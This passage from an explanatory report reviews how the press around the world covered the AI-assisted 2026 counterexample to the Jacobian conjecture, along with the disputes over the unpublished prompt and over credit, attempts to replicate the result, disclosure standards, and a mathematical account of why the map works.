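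None of these articles discussed the connection further. It doesn't affect whether the counterexample is correct, but in July the claim that Fable had done important work rested on the word of someone whose employer sells Fable. Smithsonian Magazine came close to raising the issue in a box on the Leiden Declaration, a June statement in which 16 mathematicians called for researchers to disclose their use of AI, credit earlier work and publish in peer-reviewed outlets. They also warned against announcing results before other mathematicians can evaluate them through formal channels. The magazine did not discuss how far a post on X that included neither the prompt nor a paper met those standards.

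Roytburg reported in one sentence that Alpöge, who might have answered such questions, did not respond to her request for comment. Smithsonian Magazine and The Week both used her article but left that sentence out, and neither quoted anything from him beyond what he had posted on X.

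## Coverage in other languages, and the errors that recurred

German and Chinese outlets reported the counterexample on 20 July, the day after Alpöge's post, and reports in Russian, Spanish, Polish and Greek followed over the next three weeks. The writers all had the same short post to work from, but they disagreed about whether the conjecture had already been disproved and whether a person or a machine had found the counterexample.

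### Germany, Russia, Spain, Poland and Greece

*Jacobi-Vermutung widerlegt* (Dobler, 2026) appeared in Dr. Web, a magazine about websites and digital business, at 9:13 a.m. German time on 20 July, less than five hours after the post. It reported that the conjecture was false and that the counterexample had held up when recalculated. The next day Kurmann (2026), in *KI widerlegt 87 Jahre alte Mathe-Vermutung, mit einem einzigen Gegenbeispiel*, wrote for the engineering site ingenieur.de that AI had casually solved one of the hardest problems in mathematics. The popular science magazine Spektrum der Wissenschaft headlined its article, *Jacobi-Vermutung*, with the claim that AI had solved a decades-old riddle during the World Cup final.

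Antipov (2026) was more cautious in *87 лет загадки*, a report of 21 July for the Russian cybersecurity site SecurityLab. He wrote that the counterexample still awaited a final check and was not yet an official discovery. He neatly explained the conjecture as the idea that a map which loses no information locally can be reversed as a whole, and said that the result, if confirmed, would refute it. But he wrongly reported that Alpöge had published an explanation along with his calculations, when the post contained none. Antipov quoted no mathematicians, Russian or foreign.

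Spain had won the World Cup final, so the timing made this a national story there. On 23 July, the technology site Teknófilo published *Mientras España ganaba el Mundial, una IA resolvió una conjetura matemática* (Luis A., 2026), whose headline says an AI solved the conjecture while Spain was winning the World Cup. The article's summary claims less, saying that Fable 5 "helps to find" a counterexample.

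In Poland, the technology magazine CHIP published Kowal's *Komputer obalił matematyczną hipotezę sprzed 87 lat* (2026) on 2 August. In the headline, Kowal credited "the computer" and added that it was strange how trivial the task was for the machine. Nobody could have known from the post that the task was trivial, since Alpöge did not say how long the model had worked or how often it had failed. Kowal also asked how long people would remain responsible for the development of mathematics.

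The Greek news site Enikos published *AI και Μαθηματικά* (2026) on 7 August. The article follows Melissa Lee's text closely, including her opening about the excitement after the World Cup final, though it changes "at the start of this week" to "recently". Like Monash Lens, it makes clear that the conjecture is false from three dimensions up and that the original two-dimensional version is unsolved. It is the latest of these reports and the most accurate about what the counterexample settled. The headline is weaker because it calls the conjecture an 87-year-old "theory".

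### China and Taiwan

Chinese writers gave the story their own national angle by mentioning Yitang Zhang, who had worked on the conjecture for seven years without success. 李 included him in the Wallstreetcn report of 20 July, and two other outlets featured him more prominently the next day.

One was the business news site Caixin (财新网), which ran a column by 李井奎 (Li Jingkui), *当雅可比猜想被AI一夜证伪* (2026). Li wrote that the conjecture and its refutation were too specialized to explain, but that he wanted to mention Zhang, who had come away from the problem empty-handed. He was calm about AI, writing that people's efforts today have meaning even if they look negligible later, and that the time to rethink intelligence will come when an AI can pose a conjecture of its own that it cannot refute.

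The AI news outlet 新智元 (Xinzhiyuan) took the opposite tone in *让张益唐苦熬7年的雅可比猜想，Fable 5竟一夜推翻证伪* (2026), which the portal ifeng carried. The article describes Zhang's seven years as "stolen" and says he washed dishes at Subway because of the conjecture. By the usual account, a faulty result of his supervisor's caused the trouble with his thesis, and the counterexample has no bearing on that. The article also quotes the reaction of Jason Lee, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley: "Math is solved."

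新智元 also said that AI now had real mathematical creativity. Part of its evidence was a "brand-new" conjecture from GPT-5.6, which 李 had also reported: a polynomial map with constant determinant has an inverse if it loses no sheets at infinity, meaning that no output has fewer inputs than the others. This was a sensible repair of the original statement, but mathematicians already knew that the repaired version was true, and it follows fairly easily from old theorems. If every output has the same number of inputs, the map is what topologists call a covering of complex space. Every loop in complex space can shrink to a point, and a connected covering of such a space has only one sheet. So the map never sends two points to the same place, and the theorem of Białynicki-Birula and Rosenlicht then gives a polynomial inverse.

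In Taiwan, TechNews' *數學界天翻地覆，代數幾何 87 年懸案「雅可比猜想」遭 Claude 證偽* (2026) reported on 21 July that the mathematical world had turned upside down. It explained that after 87 years of failed proofs, nobody needs to prove the conjecture any more because it is wrong.

The Chinese news site 观察者网 published a long explainer on 23 July. It compares the map to stretching a rubber sheet without flattening any small part, and asks whether the sheet can still fold so that two places meet. The comparison correctly conveys local and global behavior, but "fold" is the wrong word because the determinant would be zero along a crease. The article also says that a determinant of −2 doubles a small volume and mirrors it. This is true for real x, y and z, but the article states the conjecture over the complex numbers, where the volume grows fourfold and is not mirrored.

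### Turkey

Searches found no Turkish report from July on the Jacobian counterexample. Turkish outlets covered Alpöge later, for other reasons, and treated him as a compatriot.

*Levent Alpöge kimdir, nereli?* (Deniz, 2026), published in the newspaper Şok on 9 September, answered readers who wanted to know who Alpöge was, where he came from and how old he was. His name had come up in a dispute between OpenAI and mathematicians over a proof. Deniz reported an allegation that someone had wanted Alpöge removed from a joint project because he worked for Anthropic.

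Much more coverage followed in November, when Alpöge announced on his website that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help, and published the argument in a language that computers can check. The headline of *Türk matematikçi, 167 yıllık problemi yapay zekayla çözdüğünü duyurdu* (2026), from Euronews' Turkish service, mentions both the Turkish mathematician and the AI. So does that of *Anthropic çalışanı Türk matematikçi, 167 yıldır çözülemeyen problemi yapay zekayla çözdüğünü iddia*, a report by the state news agency Anadolu Ajansı that relied on The Wall Street Journal. The newspaper Yeni Akit's *Türk matematikçi 167 yıldır çözülemeyen soruyu çözdü* (2026) reports that a Turkish mathematician solved a question that had stood for 167 years. Its summary mentions Claude only as support, and its headline leaves Claude out, whereas Kowal's headline had mentioned the computer but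 not the mathematician.

### "Solved" for "disproved"

Calling the conjecture "solved" can mislead, because many readers will think it was proved, when the counterexample shows it is false. The word does fit the question of whether the conjecture is true, which is now settled at least in three or more dimensions. Luis A. called the conjecture solved in his headline. Kurmann and Spektrum both clarified the word by adding the German for "disproved", and Smithsonian Magazine corrected itself with "solving—or technically, disproving".

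None of these headlines has "proved", which would have been simply wrong. The looser word does little harm when "counterexample" appears nearby.

李 made a more serious mistake in the summary of the Wallstreetcn report, which says that people had "disproved" the conjecture several times before and that flaws were later found. The best-known failures were announced proofs, not disproofs. An expert can miss a mistake in a long proof, as happened with Dean's, but not in three short polynomials, so the history of failed proofs was a much weaker reason for doubt than the summary suggested.

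### Doubt that outlived the checks

Writers did not become more certain as time passed. The table gives their wording in translation.

| Article | Date | Status of the conjecture | Who did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dobler | 20 July | Disproved | Claude Fable found the counterexample |
| 李 | 20 July | "Officially" still unsolved | Alpöge, with Fable's help |
| Antipov | 21 July | Final check still ahead | Alpöge, with Claude's help |
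| 新智元 | 21 July | Thoroughly disproved | Fable 5 |
| TechNews | 21 July | Wrong | Claude |
| Kowal | 2 August | "Most probably" disproved | The computer |
| Enikos | 7 August | False from three dimensions up | Alpöge, using Fable |

Caution was reasonable for a few hours. 李 reported that several people had confirmed the determinant and the three points by symbolic, numerical and exact rational calculation, yet concluded that the conjecture was officially unsolved because there was no preprint or peer review. But no official body decides when a conjecture is settled, and readers could do the whole check themselves.

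In an article published on 21 July, Antipov wrote that other specialists had begun to check the result, but several had already finished. By then, Ramos and colleagues had an entry dated 20 July in Isabelle's archive, and at least two people had published checks in Lean. On the evening of 21 July, Tao explained the counterexample on his blog and treated its correctness as settled.

Kowal wrote "most probably" two weeks after the post, so he has no such excuse. The phrase is also inconsistent with his headline, which states as fact that the computer refuted the conjecture. PULSE's English-language brief made the same error, describing the result at the end of July as still awaiting outside verification. This misleads readers into thinking that experts are undecided about something they had settled on the first day.

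### Two dimensions, and the age of the problem

Antipov's article does not mention the two-variable case. He placed the counterexample in three-dimensional space but wrote about the fate of the whole 87-year-old conjecture, so a reader could easily conclude that nothing was left to prove. In September, theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematics account on Mastodon, described the two-variable case as still "open in general" while discussing a new paper.

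This omission is worse than it looks, because the two-variable case is the oldest part of the problem. Wikipedia's Japanese article *ヤコビアン予想* (2026), as it stood on 25 July, gives the history correctly in a few lines. It attributes the two-variable conjecture to Kraus in 1884 and the conjecture for any number of variables to Keller in 1939, and it lists the two-variable case as still open.

The statement that Alpöge disproved is 87 years old. Kraus's version, which the counterexample does not affect, is more than a century old and still open. Writers who mixed up the two ages often gave the open problem's age to the part that Alpöge had settled. 李 wrote of a "hundred-year" problem in the headline and an 87-year-old one in the text. Enikos put 87 years beside "more than a century", as Fortune had. 观察者网 harmlessly rounded 87 down to 80 in a subheading.

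The Japanese article adds a detail that most news reports lacked: Keller's polynomials had whole-number coefficients. If a map and its inverse both have whole-number coefficients, their determinants are whole numbers that multiply to 1, so each must be 1 or −1. Alpöge's map has determinant −2, but a small change fixes this. Replacing y by 2y and z by 2z makes every coefficient in the three outputs even. Halving the outputs then leaves whole-number coefficients and a determinant of −2 × 4 ÷ 8 = −1. The three colliding points still collide once their y and z coordinates are halved, so the modified map refutes the conjecture in Keller's original 1939 setting.

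### Fable working alone

The most common claim that the post doesn't support is that the model did everything. Alpöge thanked Fable only for "working" during the final, which leaves open how they divided the work. Kurmann's "AI disproves", the TechNews headline and Kowal's reference to a computer all leave Alpöge out. Even the careful Japanese article reports that Alpöge said Fable discovered the example, but his post doesn't say that.

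Some writers added details that are not in the post. According to 观察者网, Alpöge and Mathew were discussing the conjecture on the night of the final, Mathew asked whether there was a counterexample, and Alpöge gave the task to the model. The post does not give Mathew's question or mention any instructions. 李 wrote that Mathew asked the question during the match, though in the post only the model's work took place then.

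An invented-sounding detail can also spread from one outlet to another. 新智元 wrote on 21 July that Fable had not tried to prove the conjecture, as humans had, but had gone straight to a counterexample in three-dimensional space. Two days later 观察者网 published almost the same sentence. Neither outlet could have learned from the post whether the model had tried a proof first.

This error is the hardest of these for a reader to correct. Anyone who doubts Kowal's "most probably" can calculate the determinant, but they can't calculate from the formulas how someone found them. The headlines also affected what people believed AI could do unaided, and many were reading mainly to find that out.

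### Names and times

李 and 新智元 wrote "Alpoge" without the two dots over the o. This trivial mistake can make articles harder to find in a search. Antipov's spelling, Альпёге, uses the Russian letter ё, which is close to the Turkish ö.

The conjecture's name causes a little confusion in Polish and German, where Kowal's "hipoteza Jacobiego" and the usual "Jacobi-Vermutung" sound as if Carl Jacobi had proposed it. Jacobi, after whom the determinant is named, died in 1851. Kowal's readers could tell that Jacobi hadn't proposed the conjecture, because Kowal named Keller as its author and gave the year 1939.

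Caixin and 新智元 both wrote in headlines that the conjecture fell "overnight", a figure of speech that readers may mistake for how long the model ran. 新智元 also dated the post to "yesterday evening" and, later in the article, to a Sunday evening. The post appeared on Sunday evening in New York, which was 10:19 on Monday morning in Beijing.

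## The dispute over the unpublished prompt and the credit

Readers could check the counterexample using only Alpöge's post, but he explained almost nothing about how he and Fable had found it. He did not publish the prompt or the reasoning trace, so outsiders could not tell how much of the work the model had done. They argued about it, often based on what they already believed about AI companies.

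### What people assumed

One early commenter wrote that unless Anthropic shared the full chat, he would assume the post was a marketing stunt and that AI had played a very small role, if any. That would mean mathematicians at Anthropic had solved an 87-year-old problem themselves and then credited the AI. Another commenter replied that a company willing to do that could also fake a chat log, which would be far easier than finding the counterexample. So publishing the chat might not have convinced the most suspicious readers.

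Others had a milder suspicion, that Alpöge might have given Fable important ideas without mentioning them in the post. He and Mathew are both strong mathematicians, and Anthropic benefits if people think its model needed little help. Nothing known about the work rules this out, and the trace would have helped to check it. One commenter guessed instead that the chat stayed private because it was probably full of dead ends and silly mistakes by both the people and the model.

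The blogger who had answered the press coverage by listing Alpöge's qualifications was sure that an expert had been steering a tool. He wrote that Alpöge used his training to point Fable toward promising regions and then recognized the polynomial that mattered. Without Alpöge, he wrote, the model would produce meaningless polynomials all day. But Alpöge had not described any steering, and recognizing the right map is the easy part, since a few lines of algebra software can calculate a determinant and compare three outputs.

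Bartosz Naskręcki also thought a person had contributed a lot. According to The Next Web, he cautioned that this was not a one-line prompt. He had not seen the prompt and, like everyone else, was waiting for Alpöge's write-up, so he was judging as a mathematician what the search must have needed.

Some people thought expert hints would not make Fable's work less impressive, since generations of graduate students had received such hints about this problem and found nothing. But that depends on the hints, because if Alpöge had suggested the weights and the degrees of the three polynomials, a conventional program could have found the rest in a large but feasible search.

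### Whether it is true, and what it says about Fable

*A Mathematician Used Claude Fable to Find a Counterexample*, a blog post from July, argues that a counterexample is true whoever found it. The blogger reasoned that in most uses of AI people have to trust the answer to some extent, but here they can test it, so it makes no difference whether the formulas came from a person, a search script, a model or a lucky guess. The blogger added that "Fable found it" is a claim about the process, and that people had verified only the result.

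Ramos and colleagues proved in Isabelle that the conjecture is false without knowing anything about Alpöge's session, so nobody needs the trace to confirm the result. But the trace matters for credit, because the formulas look the same whether Alpöge only told Fable to keep trying or designed the whole search and had it write the code. The model did a programmer's job if he designed the search, but if he only encouraged it, the model did something specialists had failed to do for decades.

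The number of attempts matters too. If one run in a thousand succeeds, a company with plenty of computing power could still get the map, but a mathematician with an ordinary subscription probably could not. Readers can't tell from one published success whether an ordinary subscription would be enough.

The blogger does not fully keep to the distinction drawn in the July post. The blogger concludes from the episode that AI works well as a research partner wherever answers are hard to find and easy to check. This may well be right, but it is a conclusion about how Fable contributed, which nobody had verified.

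Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen conflated the two questions in a different way. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, a technical report from the University of Texas at El Paso, they complain that AI systems do not explain their answers, particularly in this case. They show that some simple properties explain which terms appear in the three polynomials, and leave the coefficients as an open problem. Their mathematics fills a real gap, but their complaint may be misdirected, because Fable may have explained the map to Alpöge in detail. Outsiders know only that he did not publish an explanation.

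A trace would not have settled every question either. On Hacker News, in a discussion started by the user j2kun, one person noted that Anthropic no longer gives users a log of a model's actual thinking, so a published conversation would have left out much of the reasoning. Another replied that an Anthropic employee could probably get the full trace. But even a full trace shows only what a model wrote while it worked, and a model can use an idea from its training data without naming the paper it came from.

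### Aaron Lou's replication

The best evidence that a language model could find the map came from a competitor, OpenAI. In the week of the post, Aaron Lou, a researcher there, reported that an internal version of Codex, the company's programming agent, had found essentially the same counterexample on its own. He said it had no access to web search, and he published the prompt and the derivation.

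Readers could therefore check Lou's prompt for mathematical hints, which they could not do with Alpöge's. They could also follow a route from the question to the formulas. OpenAI had no reason to help Anthropic with a publicity stunt, though it had an obvious reason to show that its own model could do the same. If that model did the mathematics without expert guidance, the blogger's claim that Fable would have produced only meaningless polynomials without Alpöge is hard to defend.

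But the answer was already public when Lou ran his experiment. Turning off web search stops a model from looking it up, and the answer is unlikely to have entered the training data within a few days, although outsiders cannot check this for an internal model. Lou himself, however, knew that the conjecture was false, that three variables were enough and that the formulas were short. Before 19 July, someone giving a model the conjecture might have asked for a proof or concentrated on two variables.

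Knowing that a counterexample exists also gives people a reason to run the model again after it fails. Before the post, a failed run was a reason to suspect that the problem was too hard or that the conjecture was true. The Hacker News user mentioned earlier said that the public GPT-5.6 Pro failed six times even with hints, so knowing that a counterexample existed did not guarantee success.

A better test would be to give a model trained before July a prompt that doesn't reveal whether the conjecture is true, repeat this many times, and count the successes. Even that would only measure what the model can do when someone has already chosen a solvable problem. Lou used a different company's model, so his derivation cannot show how Fable reached the map or what Alpöge told it.

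### The "clean room" attempt

Some people tried to reconstruct Fable's route with Fable itself. SonOfLilit, in *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*, called the method "clean room" reverse engineering, after the practice of having one team describe a product and a separate team rebuild it from the description. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for a reasoning trace.)

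SonOfLilit showed the counterexample to one copy of Fable and asked for instructions that would lead to it without revealing it. A second copy, which had not seen the answer, tried to follow them. When it succeeded, SonOfLilit asked the first copy to remove some details. When it got lost, the first copy read a status report and added hints. After enough rounds, the second copy found a counterexample.

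The hints that SonOfLilit thought important were:

- Avoid the standard reductions to polynomials of degree 3, which turn a simple example into a complicated one by adding variables.
- Work in three dimensions, since two are probably too few.
- Look for a map that sends three inputs to a typical output, because a two-to-one map cannot work.
- Build the map out of two simpler ones whose determinants are x and c/x, with c constant, and make sure that the trouble at x = 0 goes away.

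The last hint works because the determinant of a composition is the product of the two determinants, so x cancels and leaves c. SonOfLilit credited the ban on two-to-one maps to "some result due to Euler". A theorem that Andrew Campbell proved in the 1970s clearly explains the ban. In a two-to-one map, the two inputs that share an output behave like the roots of a quadratic equation, so a simple formula gives either one from the other. Campbell showed that a Keller map with this kind of symmetry always has an inverse. When three inputs share an output, the symmetry can fail, as it does for the roots of a typical cubic.

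A copy of Fable that knew the answer wrote these hints, which together rule out most of the places someone might look. SonOfLilit also kept adjusting the instructions until they worked, so the final success was close to guaranteed. The experiment shows that Fable can finish the construction if it gets a good plan, but it can't show whether Fable came up with such a plan in July or Alpöge supplied one.

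It would have been more informative to keep removing hints until the second copy failed, to show roughly how much help the model needs. SonOfLilit wrote that the hints could have been even simpler, but that it was time to sleep. SonOfLilit is not a mathematician and relied on Fable to judge where the second copy had gone wrong. Because Anthropic hides its models' chains of thought, even the successful run did not produce the reasoning trace people had been asking for.

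### Did the map come from an older example?

j2kun had raised another possibility, that Fable had adapted a known example. The Russian mathematician Anatoli Vitushkin published rational maps of the complex plane in 1999 that have a constant determinant but no inverse. A rational map may divide by polynomials, so Vitushkin's maps did not disprove the conjecture.

The map that sends (x, y) to (x², y/(2x)) is a simple example of this kind, though not one of Vitushkin's. Its determinant is 2x × 1/(2x) = 1, and it sends both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) to (1, 1/2). It fails as a counterexample because it divides by x and so has no value where x is zero. The best-known of Vitushkin's maps is also two-to-one and breaks down along a line. Alpöge's map has three variables, is three-to-one at a typical output, and involves no division.

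j2kun's evidence was a conversation in which Claude wrote that the seed was "almost certainly" Vitushkin's example. But that Claude had no more access to Alpöge's session than anyone else did. It was guessing from the resemblance between the maps, so its confidence adds nothing. The resemblance is real, and it shows that Vitushkin's work could have been a starting point. Someone who reached the same structure from a different direction would have produced the same resemblance.

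Another participant pointed out that a gap remained between Vitushkin's construction and a polynomial counterexample, and that Vitushkin's work was probably in the training data. They suggested that Alpöge and Mathew might even have put the construction in the prompt. That would matter for the credit, because choosing the right old example to adapt could have been most of the insight. j2kun thought the episode came close to "lore laundering", apparently meaning that other people's knowledge gets passed off as new when it comes from a model. Another user preferred to call it standing on the shoulders of giants.

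Adrian Vasiu made a separate complaint about sources. He had written a draft with Alexander Borisov and Ofer Gabber on closely related ideas, a version of which is dated January 2025. On 20 July, the day after Alpöge's post, a seven-page AI-generated paper about a three-variable counterexample appeared on the site ulam.ai. Vasiu said it contained notation and concepts taken from the draft. After a student sent him another AI-written paper that used the same framework, he suggested the draft had become part of AI training data.

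Similar notation is better evidence of copying than a similar construction, because two people working independently would rarely choose the same symbols. But Vasiu's evidence concerned papers written after the post, and it does not show that Fable used the draft to find the map. Alpöge said on 9 September that the three deserved credit to the extent that their method could have led to the counterexample, but he did not say whether it had.

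### Anthropic's footnote and the missing write-up

Anthropic gave its only known detail about the prompt on 10 August, in a footnote to *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). The article is mainly about a result from Claude's attempt on the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6 percent of the zeros in question satisfy the hypothesis, and an unreleased version of Claude raised that lower bound to 67.2 percent.

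Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to try to prove the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. He contributed little beyond messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself". Anthropic added in the footnote that a prompt with "similar encouragement" had helped Claude disprove the Jacobian conjecture.

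Anthropic's footnote says the prompt included encouragement, which makes it somewhat more likely that Fable did much of the mathematics, since encouragement requires no expertise. But the prompt may also have included other instructions, and Anthropic did not say who wrote it, how long it was or how many runs it took. The claim also comes from the company that sells the model. Naskręcki could still be right that the prompt was more than one line, and the footnote does not rule out the mild suspicion that Alpöge had supplied ideas of his own.

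Alpöge had promised a full write-up in July, but neither it nor the prompt and the trace seem to have appeared by early December. In September van den Essen still could not tell how Alpöge had found the example, and in October *Alpöge's counterexample to the JC, Economic Stabilization, and Zhao's Vanishing Conjecture* still cited the post on X as the source. By then Alpöge had published other, much longer work, so he may have moved on. Other mathematicians had also explained the map, which made a write-up less necessary for understanding it, though they could not explain how he and Fable had found it.

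### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians had published standards for this situation seven weeks before the post, in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026). The declaration grew out of a conference at Leiden University in September 2025, and a working group of 16, including Naskręcki, wrote it over the next eight months. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and by late November it had 4,445 signatures.

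| What the working group asks for | What Alpöge did |
|---|---|
| Disclose the tools and computing resources used | Named the model, but gave no prompt, settings or running time |
| Find and credit the sources that made a result possible | Thanked Mathew in the post, and discussed earlier work in September |
| Keep credit and responsibility with people | Posted under his own name, but thanked the model as a friend |
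| Make results easy to review, with formal proofs where feasible | Gave formulas that anyone can check, while other people wrote the formal proofs |
| Publish in peer-reviewed venues | Published no paper |

The post falls furthest short on disclosure. The group wants papers to have a section on tools and computing resources. A post on X has little room for one, but Alpöge could have linked to a longer document. Gao gives a basic disclosure in a footnote to his July paper on further counterexamples, where he writes that the main idea and framework are his and that Claude Fable 5 assisted with the proofs and the writing. He doesn't include his prompts either, but readers at least know how he divided the work.

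The working group warns that companies announce results through press releases and blog posts without the information needed to evaluate them. The case for peer review is weaker for Alpöge's result because, although he announced it informally, readers could check it the same day. The warning applies much better to what people later claimed about Fable. The group predicted that such announcements would lead reporters to overstate what the tools had done and undervalue earlier human work, and that companies would use single mathematical tasks to advertise their products' general reasoning ability.

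The request to keep credit with people is the hardest to apply. The working group holds that automated systems should receive neither credit nor responsibility, so it would presumably agree with the blogger who objected to treating Fable as an author. But if the model did find the map largely by itself, calling the discovery Alpöge's would be misleading. In that case, authorship and disclosure can be treated separately, with Alpöge taking responsibility for the result and an accurate account of the work saying that Fable did most of it. Readers had no such account, only the joke about two close friends.

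Some of the people behind the declaration had made similar complaints about OpenAI's unit distance result in May. *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, an article from the British Institute of Mathematics and its Applications, quotes Rodrigo Ochigame of Leiden University, who listed closed access, poor attribution and a lack of transparency about methods and resources. Jim Portegies, who convened the working group, said that technology companies often withhold key details of how their AI reached its conclusions, Gizmodo reported. Closed access was less of a problem with the Jacobian result, because Fable 5 was already on sale and anyone could test it. The other complaints also apply to Alpöge's post.

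### How companies announced later results

Anthropic disclosed far more about the zeta-function result in August than Alpöge had about the Jacobian conjecture in July. It published a paper and an appendix in which Claude explained how it reached the result, and it reported that the model had produced 31 million tokens of text in total (a token is a word or part of one). It also reported that, of the 60 subagents, two developed the key ideas, 13 contributed to them, 30 tried to find new ideas and failed, 13 checked the arguments and two helped write the paper. Alpöge and Ralph Furman, another Anthropic mathematician, studied the result, and two outside experts read the paper at short notice. Claude also helped produce a proof in Lean.

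That article shows what the human contributed and how much of the model's effort was wasted. Publishing the same information about the Jacobian conjecture would have ended most of the July argument. Anthropic needed more documentation in August because the result was a long proof that nobody could check by putting in numbers. Disclosure also made a better story for Anthropic when the person prompting the model was not a mathematician.

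OpenAI gave even larger figures in September, when it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's system built a flow that starts smooth and breaks down in finite time under a smooth outside force. The official rules accept such a breakdown as a solution, though whether it can happen without a force is still open. About 10,000 agents worked at once, exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced roughly 130 billion tokens. They had a solution after 88 hours, and writing and checking it in Lean took another 17.

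Despite all this detail, a dispute over credit followed, with Alpöge now on the other side. He and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on the closely related Euler equations, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Awan reports that Buckmaster had put drafts into Codex, so he asked OpenAI whether its new model had been trained on those sessions. He made clear that he did not know. OpenAI later said that his prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system in any way, and that its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's unpublished work. It acknowledged that rumors of solved Millennium problems, which turned out to be about Buckmaster and Alpöge, had helped prompt the project.

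Buckmaster wanted to know where the system's ideas came from, and Vasiu had asked the same question about the Jacobian papers. Counts of agents and tokens measure only how much work a system did. To answer the question, a company has to say what its model was trained on, and outsiders can't easily check the answer.

In November, Alpöge published a computer-checkable proof of the Riemann hypothesis. ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) still called it a claim on 21 November. The teams behind Lean certified the proof the day after he announced it, according to Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026). As in July, people could verify the result without knowing how he and Claude had divided the work.

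Raw Story reported that on 7 December Alpöge announced on X proofs of many famous statements in number theory, including the abc conjecture. He said he had done the work with a colleague and "heavily heavily" with Claude. The abc conjecture, from 1985, is about the prime factors of three whole numbers, two of which add up to the third. This time he released only the statements of the theorems, written in Lean, with the placeholder "sorry" in place of each proof. Daniel Litt noted that there were no proofs yet but expected them shortly, and Alpöge said the work would be out soon.

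Alpöge's July disproof was complete, but readers had no account of how it was discovered. When he announced results in December, they had no proof to check and still not much of an account. He was quicker to credit other people this time, writing that he was certain Peter Scholze and his collaborators had got to some of the results first. He was less clear about Claude's part. He wrote that the key was finding "the right definition", after which everything was ready. Although Alpöge had not said who found the definition, Markus Buehler of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took the news to mean that, if the results held up, AI had begun to invent the concepts that solve whole families of problems.

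## How the counterexample was explained and extended, July to November

Alpöge's promised write-up did not appear, but other mathematicians worked out in four days why his map behaves as it does. David Speyer of the University of Michigan explained it on 20 and 23 July on the Secret Blogging Seminar, a group blog by mathematicians. Tao published his own explanation on 21 July, and Gao based a paper on Speyer's. All three describe the same idea in different terms, and it is easiest to follow with cubic equations.

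### A cubic equation with one root marked

Call the outputs of the map a, b and c, in the order of the post, and use them as coefficients of an equation in a new unknown t:

c t³ − 2t² + b t − 2a = 0

Each output gives one cubic equation of this kind, always with −2 in front of t². For any input (x, y, z) in which x is not zero, the number t = y + 1/x is a root of the equation given by that input's output. The derivative of the cubic there is 2/x, which is never zero, so the root is simple, meaning that no other root coincides with it.

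Each input therefore corresponds to a cubic from this family with one simple root marked, and the map returns the cubic without the mark. Mboya, Mboya and Kinyanjui (2026) describe the map in nearly the same way in *Ramification Divisors and Twisted Nambu Brackets of Keller Maps*.

The cubic and its marked root t also determine the input. Let D be the cubic's derivative at t, 3ct² − 4t + b. Then x = 2/D and y = t − D/2, and the formula for c gives z.

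The three points in the post all map to (−1/4, 0, 0). For that image, the equation is −2t² + 1/2 = 0, which has roots −1/2 and 1/2, and D = −4t. At t = −1/2, D is 2, so x = 1 and y = −3/2, and the formula for c gives z = 13/2. At t = 1/2, D is −2, which gives the point (−1, 3/2, 13/2).

The third point, (0, 0, −1/4), belongs to a root at infinity. As c approaches zero, the cubic becomes a quadratic, and one of its three roots grows without limit while the corresponding x approaches zero. Inputs with x = 0 are the cubics whose marked root is at infinity. For these inputs, the formulas reduce to a = z + 4y², b = y and c = 0, so every output with c = 0 comes from exactly one such input.

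The map satisfies the conjecture's condition because it has a smooth inverse on a small region around every point. If the coefficients of a cubic change slightly, a simple root moves slightly and smoothly, without running into another root. Near any given input, the output therefore determines the marked root, and with it the input. This means the map's determinant is never zero and must be constant, which is why all the coefficients that Tao had counted cancel. But the map has no overall inverse, because a typical cubic has three simple roots and any of them can be the marked one, so a typical output comes from three inputs.

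Double roots give no input, because D is zero there and x would have to be 2/0. For example, the output (0, 0, 2) has the equation 2t²(t − 1) = 0. Its only simple root is 1, which gives the single input (1, 0, 0). Moving the output slightly, to (−0.0001, 0, 2), splits the double root into two simple ones near 0.01 and −0.01, whose inputs have x near −50 and 50. As the output moves back to (0, 0, 2), these two inputs go to infinity in opposite directions.

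An output can therefore have three inputs, one or none. It has none when all three roots coincide. For example, the equation for (1/27, 2/3, 2) is 2(t − 1/3)³ = 0, so the map never produces that output.

### Why the marked cubics fill ordinary space

It is easy to invent a space of pairs on which forgetting a mark is locally reversible and globally three-to-one. To refute the conjecture, the space must also be ordinary three-dimensional space, with three coordinates that can take any values independently. Most spaces defined by equations do not have such coordinates. In the equation xy = 1, for instance, choosing x determines y, but x cannot be zero, so the solutions do not form a complete line.

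Tao checked this by factoring. A cubic with a marked root is a linear polynomial times a quadratic one. In the notation used here, which differs from his by signs and scaling,

c t³ − 2t² + b t − 2a = (xt − u)(gt² − ht + k).

The two factors have five coefficients, x, u, g, h and k. They have to meet two conditions:

- xh + ug = 2, which puts −2 in front of t²
- gu² − hux + kx² = 2

The left side of the second condition is the resultant of the two factors, a number that is zero exactly when they share a root. Fixing it at a nonzero value keeps the marked root simple. It also fixes the scaling of the factors, since multiplying the linear factor by a number and dividing the quadratic by the same number leaves their product unchanged but changes the resultant.

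The five coefficients satisfy two conditions, so the solutions form a three-dimensional set. For each fixed value of x, the solutions form a plane. If x is not zero, u and g can be anything, and the first condition then determines h and the second determines k. If x is zero, the conditions become ug = 2 and gu² = 2, so u must be 1 and g must be 2, while h and k can be anything.

Tao called this last step a key miracle. A quadratic and a cubic equation in two unknowns can have up to six common solutions, and six solutions would have given six separate planes at x = 0. Since there is only one, each value of x has a single plane, and the remaining step is to show that these planes join smoothly.

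They do, and this is where the formulas come from. Since u is 1 when x is 0, write u = 1 + xy. The two conditions together then force g to equal 2 − 3xy plus something divisible by x², so write g = 2 − 3xy − x²z. The remaining two coefficients turn out to be polynomials as well:

- h = y + 3xy² + xz + x²yz
- k = 2(1 + xy)²z + 8y² + 6xy³

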